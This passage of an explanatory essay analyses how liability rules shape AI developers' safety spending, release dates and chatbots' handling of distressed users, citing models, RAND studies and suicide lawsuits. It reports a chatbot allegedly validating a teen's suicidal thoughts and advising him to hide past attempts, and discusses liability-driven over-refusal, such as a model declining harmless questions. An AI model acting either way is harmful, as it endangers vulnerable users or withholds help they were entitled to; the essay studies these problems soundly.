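Some developers are judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. Suppose a company with $30 billion in assets has a 2% risk of causing a $100 billion disaster, and could halve that risk by spending $500 million. This would reduce expected harm by $1 billion. But the company can lose only its $30 billion, so under strict liability the precaution reduces its own expected loss by just $300 million, which is too little to give it a financial reason to spend the $500 million.

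Negligence works better here. If a court would consider the precaution reasonable care, taking it frees the company from all liability. The company avoids a 2% chance of losing $30 billion, an expected loss of $600 million, so it spends the $500 million. Shavell shows that negligence has this advantage generally, but only if the company has enough assets. With assets of $20 billion, the company would avoid an expected loss of only $400 million and would skip the precaution under either rule.

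Whether an AI company could pay for the harm it caused depends on the size of the disaster. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout concluded that the largest technology companies could pay a $20 billion liability but that many AI startups could not. Trout had expected inability to pay to be the industry's main problem but came to think that the race for customers was at least as important. As an intuitive test, Trout asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Friedman has much larger disasters in mind. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion in damage, and one estimate puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. Both could be right, since a company that can easily pay $20 billion still could not pay for a pandemic.

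Developers also escape paying when nobody can trace the harm to them. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not the cause. Suppose victims of a type of fraud can't tell which AI system the fraudsters used, and one company's system was used in 30% of the cases. No victim can show that this company probably caused their loss, so it pays nothing. Shavell discusses an alternative in which the company would pay 30% of each victim's loss, which would restore the right incentive if courts could estimate the percentage. When injurers escape because they are hard to catch, courts can instead raise the damages. A company that pays for only one in four of the injuries it causes should pay four times the harm when it is caught.

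Some chains of events are too long for any of these remedies. In one of Weil's examples, Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts someone. No court would make Meta pay for that person's injuries.

Weil proposes charging developers punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, after near misses with catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 in harm. Ordinary damages would total $10 million. But a system that deceives people might have done something far worse, and the court finds that deploying it created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm was $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages. Current law makes this difficult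 because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award such large multiples of the harm.

The proposal also requires the court to quantify a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, even if only implicitly, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed. Anyone who wants to reward developers for averted harm faces a similar problem. They could make Weil's first argument, but often there would be no failure for a jury to examine.

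### When the two errors cancel out

These unpaid damages can cancel out the missing reward for averted harm when it comes to scale. Suppose the driving service owes nothing for its 2 injuries because it took reasonable care. If the taxis pay for 80% of the harm they do, the service earns $1 million plus $8 million, which equals society's gain of $9 million. But if the taxis pay for none of it, the unpaid benefit is five times the unpaid harm.

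Courts may already be making this trade-off. *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (Hylton, 2008) argues that the choice between strict liability and negligence depends partly on how much of an activity's benefits and risks fall on other people. On this account, the negligence rule acts as a rough subsidy for activities that benefit others.

Reducing developers' liability to offset the lack of reward for averting harm makes them operate more, but it also makes them take less care and doesn't make them do more to protect others. If the driving service paid for only half of the harm it caused, it would break even and could open. But the $600,000 sensor would then save it only $500,000, so it would leave the sensor out and injure one more person every year. The alarm would still cost $600,000 and earn nothing.

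The errors can also fall on entirely different products. Imagine that one company could build a system for detecting outbreaks. It would lose $2 million on the system but avert $6 million in harm to strangers. Another company sells a voice-cloning tool, which makes $3 million and helps fraudsters steal $6 million that nobody can trace to it. Across the two companies, the unpaid benefit equals the unpaid harm. Yet the outbreak detector, which would leave society $4 million better off, does not get built, and the cloning tool, which leaves society $3 million worse off, does. (This counts the stolen money as a pure loss, although the thieves gain it.)

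*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a business that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. More capable AI is more productive, but if the business also gives it access to more data and systems, a break-in does more damage. When the potential losses are high enough, the business should respond to better AI by deploying less of it. If some of the losses fall on outsiders, deploying less is right for society in more situations than it is for the business.

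For these reasons, Weil argues that developers should pay for their risks and that governments should subsidise the kinds of AI that benefit outsiders. Weil allows an exception if making developers pay would destroy more outside benefit than the harm it prevented, and there is no better-targeted way to reward the benefit. The driving service fits that exception if nobody pays for taxi injuries and no credit is available. A general-purpose AI system that might cause a catastrophe fits it much less well, because its developer may be able to make it a lot safer without making it much less useful. Weil wants liability to apply when a developer can do that.

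### How liability can lower safety investment

In the three-choice model, a company always takes more care per ride when it has to pay for more of the harm it causes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that new liability can raise or lower safety investment when a developer sells its model to other businesses.

Tsoy's model has one AI provider and several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation. The provider and the agencies can each reduce such accidents by collecting more data for safety training. The provider invests first and then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies then make their own safety investments and compete for customers.

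At first the provider is not liable for anything, but it still invests in safety because agencies will pay more for a safer model. It has to share the savings with the agencies when they bargain, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The agencies would be better off if they all paid it to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce that result. Here too, harm is priced, but the company that averts it collects only part of the price. The agencies themselves tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's profits, because each wants lower costs than its rivals.

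Tsoy then makes the provider liable for accidents as well. Some of the new cost is avoidable through safety training, and some remains however much the companies invest. Investment depends on two quantities multiplied together:

(margin before avoidable accident costs) × (avoidable accident costs)

The margin is the most that any customer would pay for a first purchase, minus the costs that safety training can't reduce. As an added illustration, suppose the new liability raises avoidable costs by 20% and cuts the margin by 10%. The product of the two rises by 8%, since 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and the companies invest more in safety. If the liability cuts the margin by 20% instead, the product falls by 4% and they invest less. Liability is therefore most effective at increasing investment when companies can reduce the accidents they have to pay for.

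Tsoy attributes the negative effect to lower profits, which limit companies' ability to invest. The equations also suggest that sales volume matters. Safety training, like the $3 million software fix, is a one-time expense that reduces the cost of everything the company then sells. When new liability raises costs, companies sell less, so the training becomes less valuable.

The model also applies to the dispute over whether developers or the businesses that deploy AI should be liable. In the model, if a government merely splits the existing liability between them, investment and profits stay the same. The developer charges higher fees to cover its new costs, and the businesses can afford the fees because they owe less to others.

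These results come from a theoretical model, not from data on company spending. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that AI neither drives any business out of the market nor changes costs very much. The fall in safety investment is also not necessarily a mistake. If a product does a lot of harm that nobody knows how to prevent, society may be better off using less of the product, and then there is less reason to spend on making it safer. That conclusion changes if the product also averts harm to outsiders, which Tsoy's model leaves out, because the lost sales then include rides that would have kept people from being hit by taxis.

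## How the asymmetry affects the date of release

The taxi example has so far treated the AI driving service as a finished product. In practice, developers keep improving their products for years and have to decide how safe a product must be before releasing it. A developer that pays for the harm it causes but earns nothing for the harm it averts will tend to wait too long, unless something else pushes it to release early.

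### The taxi example over time

Suppose the AI service could open in year 1, when it would do $12 million in harm to bystanders. Testing reduces that figure by $2 million a year until it reaches $2 million in year 6, where it stays. The taxis go on doing $10 million in harm a year, and nobody pays for any of it. In this version the service earns $3 million a year before liability. (These numbers are invented too.)

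| Year | Harm the AI service would cause | Developer's result under strict liability | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 million | −$9 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $10 million | −$7 million | $3 million |
| 3 | $8 million | −$5 million | $5 million |
| 4 | $6 million | −$3 million | $7 million |
| 5 | $4 million | −$1 million | $9 million |
| 6 | $2 million | $1 million | $11 million |

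Opening is worthwhile for society in year 1, but the developer waits until year 6. Society misses the gains from the first five years, which add up to $25 million.

In year 1 the AI service would hurt more people than the taxis do, and opening is worthwhile only because its earnings exceed the extra harm. Someone who cared only about injuries would wait until year 3, when the AI service becomes safer than the taxis. Strict liability delays the opening three more years, until the service's cars do 80% less harm than the taxis.

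A prevention credit of $10 million a year would make the developer's result equal society's gain, and the service would open in year 1. (The credit would have to be smaller if some of the taxis' harm were already priced.)

Too little liability causes the opposite mistake, releasing too early. If courts decided that the developer had taken reasonable care and owed nothing, it would earn $3 million in any year it operated. So it would have opened a year earlier, even though its cars would have done $14 million in harm that year and left society $1 million worse off.

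In the table, the cars improve as quickly in testing as they would on the road. If they improve only by carrying passengers, waiting doesn't help the developer. It would have to lose $25 million over five years to earn $1 million a year afterwards. At an interest rate of 5%, that income is worth only about $20 million, so the developer would never open the service.

### A model of liability and launch dates

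A fuller model would let the developer choose how much to spend on safety as well as when to launch. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, built one for self-driving cars. It has four parts:

1. **The safety stock.** The company starts with no knowledge of how to make its car safe. Spending adds to a stock of safety knowledge, S, and 7% of the stock goes out of date each year. The car has 0.12/(0.05 + S) accidents a year, so a stock of 1.57 makes it as safe as a conventional car, at 7.4 accidents a year per 100 cars.
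2. **The liability share.** The average accident does about $39,200 in damage. The company pays a fixed share of this, however careful it was, and the car's owner is responsible for the rest. But owners don't take all of their part into account, because they have insurance or couldn't pay. On the model's figures, an owner responsible for the full $39,200 acts as if it were about $22,000.
3. **Pricing.** The company is the only seller of self-driving cars and always charges the most profitable price. Raising its liability share makes its cars more expensive, and it sells fewer of them.
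4. **Launch.** The company starts selling when the keenest buyer would pay enough to cover the cost of production and the expected damages.

Buyers choosing between the two kinds of car ignore about $17,000 of the damage from each accident in a conventional car, so the company can't charge them for averting that harm. The more of its own cars' accidents the company has to pay for, the safer the cars must be before it can sell any. With no liability, it launches at a rate of 12 accidents a year per 100 cars. Under full liability, it can't sell profitably until that rate falls to about 6.7, which is lower than the rate for conventional cars.

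Dawid and Muehlheusser then ran the model with figures from the US car market, mostly for 2017. The company never develops the car if its liability share is above 0.29. Below that, a higher share makes the car safer in the long run but slows progress at first. For about the first eight years, the car is safest if the company has no liability, and it takes 20 years for a share of 0.29 to produce the safest car.

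This happens because safety spending reduces the damages the company pays on every car it sells. Once it sells a lot of cars, a higher liability share gives it a strong reason to make them safer. Before launch and for some years afterwards, it has few sales on which to save damages, and the higher share reduces those sales further. The company spends some money on safety even with no liability, because buyers will pay more for a safer car, but it spends much less than would be best for society. Even so, the best liability share in these simulations was zero.

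A negligence rule worked better in the simulation. Under this rule, the company pays for all the damage from its cars until they meet a safety standard and for none of it afterwards, so it hurries to meet the standard. The best standard was about 8.5 accidents a year per 100 cars. That is 15% worse than a conventional car, but launching then is still worthwhile because some buyers value self-driving so highly. A stricter standard delays the launch, and one that is much too strict does more harm than good. A regulator that banned sales until the car met a minimum standard would get similar results.

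Dawid and Muehlheusser had no data on what it costs to make a self-driving car safer, and they chose the cost parameters so that a threshold like 0.29 would exist. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how much liability real carmakers could bear. The company would develop the car under any liability share if safety research were cheap enough, and under none if it were expensive enough. The model also assumes that the company has no competitors and that its cars get safer through spending, not through experience on the road. The model's explanation of why liability slows early progress is more convincing than its numbers.

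Evidence from other industries is mixed. Dawid and Muehlheusser cite a 1988 survey in which about a third of firms said the threat of liability had led them to make products safer, and as many said it had led them not to introduce new ones. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites research by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. But Galasso and Luo also found that suppliers innovated less when reforms reduced liability in health care.

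The best liability rule may also change as a technology matures. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who uses an AI system that sometimes makes things up. Making the expert liable is better only if it leads the expert to check the system's answers. Once the system is accurate enough that nobody needs to check them, making the developer liable is better because it gives the developer a reason to improve the system further. A government could therefore start with light liability for developers and increase it later, although developers who expected the increase would take it into account from the start.

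### What waiting for safer cars would cost

In 2017 two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how many lives it would cost to wait for better self-driving cars. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios for the United States:

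| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until 90% safer |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer than human drivers | 2035 | 2040 |
| Self-driving cars account for 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The researchers ran 500 scenarios. In most of them, early release saved more lives in the short term than waiting did. Waiting didn't save more lives in the long term in any of them.

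They assumed that self-driving cars improve faster when they drive more miles, and thought it implausible that the cars would improve quickly without widespread use. In the two scenarios above, however, the cars become 90% safer only five years sooner with early release. Much of the gap in lives saved seems to come from how slowly people replace their cars. A car that goes on sale in 2020 has a 20-year head start in replacing human drivers, even if it isn't very good at first.

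Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that users enter their own assumptions about how fast people will adopt the cars and how fast the cars will improve, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. It doesn't predict either rate. The agreement among all 500 scenarios is therefore good evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on one particular assumption, but not that the real future lies within the range the researchers tried.

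RAND asked what regulators should require, but strict liability can cause the same delay even when no regulator requires it. In the taxi example, the developer waits until its cars are 80% safer than the taxis, which is between RAND's two stricter thresholds.

Kalra did not conclude that companies should release their cars the moment they beat the average driver. A crash could cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry and cost more lives than waiting would have. Kalra therefore thought the right answer was probably somewhere in between. A backlash is also an externality, since a company that releases a bad car too early damages its rivals' business as well as its own. (Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time. RAND says that this had no influence on the work.)

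A broader criticism is that average safety is the wrong test. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines self-driving cars that cut annual US road deaths from about 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children hit on marked crossings by cars running red lights. In another of Koopman's examples, robotaxi passengers face no risk, while the risk to pedestrians triples. Total deaths fall in both cases, so a prevention credit based on the total would reward the company.

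Koopman also doubts that anyone can tell at the time of release whether a car is safer than a human driver. It isn't fair to compare a new robotaxi on good roads with a group of drivers that includes drunk people in 20-year-old cars. Deaths are rare enough that a reliable comparison can take years, and a software update can make earlier data out of date. RAND likewise said there was no accepted method for showing that a car had reached a given level of safety.

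Still, Koopman agrees with RAND that once a car is no worse than human drivers on average, there is no reason to hold it back until that average improves further, provided it meets other conditions. One condition is that it doesn't substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group, such as pedestrians. Researchers have since measured crash rates for driverless taxis, which show how safe those cars became but not how much of the improvement came from releasing them early.

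### Harm that nobody can undo

A company that finds a fault in its taxis can take them off the road the same day, but some mistakes are permanent, and the risk of one makes it more valuable to delay release. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry decides when to switch to a new technology that might turn out to be very harmful.

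In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology has a hidden danger. If it does, the danger emerges after 20 years on average. Industries that have adopted the technology will then want to switch back, but each has a 50% chance of being stuck with it. Every year that passes without a disaster makes it less likely that there is a hidden danger. An industry should therefore switch only when

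extra output this year > (chance that a disaster strikes this year and leaves the industry stuck) × (total future loss from being stuck).

At the start, the chance on the right is 20% × 5% × 50%, or 0.5% a year. If the damage would cancel out everything the new technology produces in an industry, getting stuck with the new technology would mean losing all the output the old one could have produced. At the interest and growth rates in the example, that output is worth 50 times one year's output. Since 0.5% of 50 is 0.25, the industry should wait until the new technology is 25% more productive than the old one. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of a hidden danger has fallen to about 8%, and a productivity advantage of 10.5% is enough.

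In the model, industries in which the damage would be greater should wait longer, and all of them have switched after about 40 years. Surprisingly, this takes almost 60 years if the new technology improves faster. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a fast-improving technology is more dangerous if industries cannot switch away from it. A few years' delay also loses relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

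Companies that pay for only part of the damage from a new technology switch to it too early. They may also adopt its uses in the wrong order, because the most harmful uses can be the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media platforms that profit from AI-generated disinformation. They suggest taxing each use of the technology by the expected damage that the company wouldn't pay for, or banning it in the most dangerous industries until it has proved fairly safe.

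This model leaves out averted harm, but it would count as a benefit of switching. If the old technology injures people every year, as the taxis do, switching has a larger immediate benefit and should happen sooner. A prevention credit would make the company consider that benefit, but not the risk of getting stuck, which may be what the company is ignoring.

Some AI products are much easier for their developers to withdraw than others. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) treat even research as irreversible, because people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how.

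### Learning before or after release

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a hidden danger becomes known over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and shows that the case for delay depends heavily on it. If people can discover the harm only by using the product, they learn nothing about it while its release is delayed.

Suppose a product provides benefits worth 10 a year, with a 35% chance that it also does 30 in damage a year. Any harm is certain to show up if everyone uses the product for a year, and has a 50% chance of showing up if half the market does. The table gives the average result over two years in a simplified version of Gans's model, using invented numbers. The last two rows assume that a year of laboratory tests is certain to reveal any harm.

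| | Release to everyone in year 1 | Release to half the market in year 1 | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals harm; product can be withdrawn | 6 | 2.75 | 0 |
| Only use reveals harm; product cannot be withdrawn | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tests reveal harm; product can be withdrawn | 6 | 6.25 | 6.5 |
| Tests reveal harm; product cannot be withdrawn | −1 | 2.75 | 6.5 |

Releasing the product to everyone loses 0.5 on average in the first year, because the benefit is 10 and the expected harm is 10.5 (35% of 30). But there is a 65% chance that the product proves safe and provides another 10 in the second year, which adds 6.5 on average. The average result is therefore 6 if the company can withdraw a harmful product. If it can't, a 35% chance of losing another 20 lowers the average to −1.

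Gans finds that a limited release is best in this example when harm can be discovered only through use and nobody can withdraw the product. Irreversibility makes an optimist more cautious, but someone who is slightly pessimistic about the product may still want to release some of it to learn whether it is harmful.

Gans thinks laboratories are good at finding the direct effects of drugs and physical products, but worse at finding harm that depends on how people react. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change people's behaviour once everyone uses it. Some AI risks are like this, but a model's ability to help someone make a weapon seems testable before release.

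Rivals can learn from one company's early release for free, just as they can copy its safety research. Each company therefore has a reason to let another go first, which adds to the delay that liability causes.

### When a prevention credit would improve the date

Competition often has the opposite effect and hastens release, because the first company into a market can win customers who never leave. A 2023 open letter that Gans quotes asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months and step back from a "dangerous race". Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and adding teams makes a disaster more likely.

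Suppose two companies could run the AI driving service, and the first to open would gain an extra $5 million from loyal customers. Society gains nothing from this, because the other company would have served the same people. Each company will try to open before the other as long as the $5 million covers the losses from opening early. Without a credit, a company that opens in year 4 loses $3 million that year and $1 million the next, which the $5 million covers. Opening in year 3 would add another $5 million in losses, for a total of $9 million.

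The table compares prizes of different sizes, assuming that the cars would have done another $2 million in harm for each year before year 1.

| Prize for opening first | Opening date without a credit | Cost to society of the wrong date | Opening date with a $10 million yearly credit | Cost to society of the wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 6 | $25 million | Year 1 | $0 |
| $5 million | Year 4 | $9 million | Two years before year 1 | $4 million |
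| $30 million | Year 1 | $0 | Five years before year 1 | $25 million |

With no race, the credit fully corrects the release date. With a small prize, the credit makes the service open too early instead of too late, but this mistake does less damage. With a $30 million prize, the race and the missing reward happen to cancel out, so adding the credit does as much damage as it would prevent if there were no race.

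A credit can also lead to a worse release date when the developer doesn't pay for its largest risks. Suppose there is no race, but every year there is a 1% chance that attackers take control of all the AI cars and do $600 million in damage. The developer has almost no assets and would pay none of the damages. This risk costs society $6 million a year on average, so the service shouldn't open until year 4. Without a credit, it opens in year 6, and society misses out on $4 million compared with opening in year 4. With a credit, it opens in year 1, and society loses $9 million on average by the same comparison. If the chance of an attack were only 0.1%, opening in year 1 would be right, and the credit would save society $22 million.

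Credits for averted harm are most likely to lead to a better release date for products like driverless taxis, if the developer pays for the accidents it causes, can withdraw the cars quickly and learns a lot from running them. They are most likely to lead to a worse one for a powerful general-purpose model that companies are racing to release, that nobody can recall, and that could cause more damage than its developer could pay for. Such a model might also avert a great deal of harm, but its developer already has strong reasons to release it early.

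A government could subtract from the credit the expected cost of the harm that the developer wouldn't pay for. In the example with the 1% risk, a credit of $4 million instead of $10 million would lead the developer to open in year 4, which is the right date. But the government would have to know that the risk was 1% and not 0.1%, probably before any such attack had happened.

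## Why a chatbot may withhold help that would prevent harm

Once a product is on sale, its developer still decides what the product will refuse to do. Suppose people in serious distress write to a company's chatbot, and the company can either let it talk with them or make it refuse. Over a year, talking averts five serious harms and causes one, because something the chatbot writes makes one person's crisis worse. Refusing averts nothing and causes nothing. If each harm costs $1 million, society is $4 million better off when the chatbot talks. But a company that pays only for caused harm owes $1 million if the chatbot talks and nothing if it refuses, so it has a reason to choose defensive refusal, which means withholding help to avoid being sued. (The numbers are invented, and it is disputed whether real chatbots avert more harm than they cause.)

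The people this chatbot helps are its users, so unlike pedestrians, they could pay for the help, but they may not pay enough. If these conversations earn $600,000 a year in subscriptions, the company still loses $400,000 a year by having them.

Making the chatbot safer can change the company's decision. Suppose that spending $300,000 a year on clinicians who help train the model would halve the harm and reduce damages to $500,000 a year. The conversations would then cost the company $800,000 a year. Under the same liability rule, a company that earned $900,000 a year from them would hire the clinicians and let the chatbot keep talking, but one that earned $600,000 would still have it refuse.

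### The argument for less liability

Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that if companies are liable for any conversation that someone later links to a death, they will respond to every sign of distress by giving out 988, the number of the US crisis line, or by ending the conversation. Miers is a law professor at the University of Akron and Yeh is a law student there. They point to a California law under which chatbots must stop conversations about mental health unless the provider has a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, such as directing users to a crisis line. A New York bill would bar chatbots from discussions suited to licensed professionals.

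Either response could make things worse. Some people feel ashamed when a chatbot sends them to a hotline, and others already know the number and came to the chatbot for something else. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help, and some avoid crisis lines because they fear a call will bring the police. Miers and Yeh would rather governments fund better detection of suicide risk, and they suggest considering liability shields like the one that protects online platforms.

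A company can't easily avoid this problem by refusing only dangerous conversations, because it is very hard to tell which ones are dangerous. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* reports that about half of the people who die by suicide deny intending to kill themselves when they see their doctors in the preceding weeks or month, and that specialists often fail to predict which patients will die. To avoid one dangerous conversation, a company may have to refuse many harmless ones with people who are lonely, anxious or getting over a breakup.

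Both articles cite social media as a precedent, because platforms hid or banned discussion of suicide when they came under pressure. But American platforms already had broad protection from liability for what their users posted, so the example suggests that such protection wouldn't stop companies from avoiding the subject when regulators and newspapers criticise them.

Copyright may be a closer precedent. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports on a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. They allege that OpenAI's software could already block users who asked for copyrighted material, but that the company chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If they are right, OpenAI was quicker to refuse requests when rights holders were likely to sue.

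### What the lawsuits have achieved so far

The Raine case is also the best-known example of what can go wrong when a chatbot keeps talking to a user about suicide. Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for homework and later told it about his plans to die. OpenAI's logs recorded 213 mentions of suicide, and according to Verfassungsblog's *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (2025), the chatbot validated his harmful thoughts and told him how to hide the signs of earlier attempts from his family. His parents want damages and a court order that would make OpenAI verify ages, offer parental controls and automatically end conversations about self-harm. Automatically ending these conversations is the kind of response that Miers and Yeh fear.

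OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It told the court that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the product and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). The referrals may help the company in court, but his death despite them is also a reason to doubt that referrals protect people. Repeating a hotline number costs a company almost nothing, and a company that expects to be sued has good reason to let its chatbot keep doing so.

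There are now many similar suits. The plaintiffs' motion to coordinate the first California cases discussed eight, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). By 1 December 2026 the coordinated group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). The main legal dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, and so subject to strict liability for defects, or a service, as OpenAI maintains. In July the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 suits, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

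Alongside these cases, a federal suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, blames ChatGPT for his suicide. In April a judge declined to pause that suit while the state court considers whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Google also faces suits over its Gemini chatbot. One, which Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reported in November, alleges that Gemini helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide.

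Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida in June. Their main complaint, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. A company could reduce this kind of liability by promising less, without having its chatbot refuse anyone.

The suits against Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, have gone further. A federal judge let the *Garcia* case proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle it, along with four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. The settlements did not resolve whether the chatbot had caused the deaths. In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection and put itself up for sale,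 citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). It had also struggled to earn money, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason.

### Did the lawsuits change how chatbots behave?

Companies changed their products after families sued. Character.AI introduced a separate model for users under 18 and began telling teenagers when they had spent more than an hour on the platform, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. In November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and later committed to predicting users' ages and giving parents more control.

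Showing that liability caused these changes is much harder. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and minors two weeks after the Raines sued, California was passing its law at about the same time, and newspapers were covering the deaths heavily. Any of these could have prompted the same safeguards. There seems to be no study comparing how a chatbot treats distressed users under stricter and looser liability, or separating the effect of lawsuits from the effect of bad publicity.

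The changes also included both withdrawing help and improving it. Character.AI withdrew help when it banned open-ended chats for minors, although the ban also removed a product that may have been harming them. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's answers. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. This is OpenAI's own measurement, but the work suggests that the company has not decided to stop talking to distressed users.

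One possible explanation is that ChatGPT would lose far more by turning away everyone who seems upset than Character.AI lost by turning away teenagers. This would fit the example in which two companies earn $900,000 and $600,000, but two real companies are too few to test the explanation. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* strongly opposes more liability but concedes that new laws don't seem to have stopped Google and OpenAI from improving their models. It predicts that smaller companies will have more trouble. For instance, the companion chatbot Nomi stays in character even in sensitive conversations, while laws like California's require chatbots to break character.

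### Do chatbots avert more harm than they cause?

The case against defensive refusal depends on chatbots helping more people than they hurt. The example in which they avert five harms for each one they cause is invented, and nobody knows the real ratio.

Miers and Yeh cite a survey of more than 1,000 users of Replika, another companion chatbot, in which 30 people said it had helped them avoid suicide. These reports deserve some weight, but the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened to those 30 people without Replika. It also couldn't include anyone who had died, and people who quit after a bad experience would have been less likely to take part. A second survey, of people aged 12 to 21, found that 13% had used chatbots for mental health advice and that more than 92% of those found it helpful. But advice can feel helpful without reducing the risk of suicide,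 and users may find a chatbot very helpful if it agrees with everything they write.

Randomised trials address the comparison problem, but they have been small and have mostly measured other outcomes. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 6 points on a 27-point scale among depressed people who used it, compared with under 3 points among those on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when they were worried about someone's safety. The trial is good evidence that a carefully supervised chatbot can relieve depression, but it provides little evidence about suicide or about unsupervised general-purpose products.

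Some evidence suggests that heavy chatbot use may be harmful. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. At the end, the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot than the others. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

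McBain and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, had 13 clinicians rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three directly answered the questions with the highest risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered those with the lowest risk, such as requests for statistics. All three were poor at distinguishing the levels of risk in between. Gemini was much less likely than the other two to answer directly, even when a question was fairly harmless. Defensive refusal would produce this pattern, but the study can't show whether Google was worried about lawsuits or simply more cautious.

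Those models are now out of date, and each test was a single question. Raine's conversations with ChatGPT lasted for months, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. A chatbot that does well on these tests could therefore still fail the people who rely on it most.

Even a tiny effect would matter at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which was 1.2 million people a week out of 800 million users. If talking to ChatGPT changed the outcome, for better or worse, for one in 10,000 of them, that would be 120 people a week. A trial with 210 participants could not detect an effect that small. Counting lawsuits could not detect it either, because the count includes only people who came to harm.

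### What doctors do when they fear lawsuits

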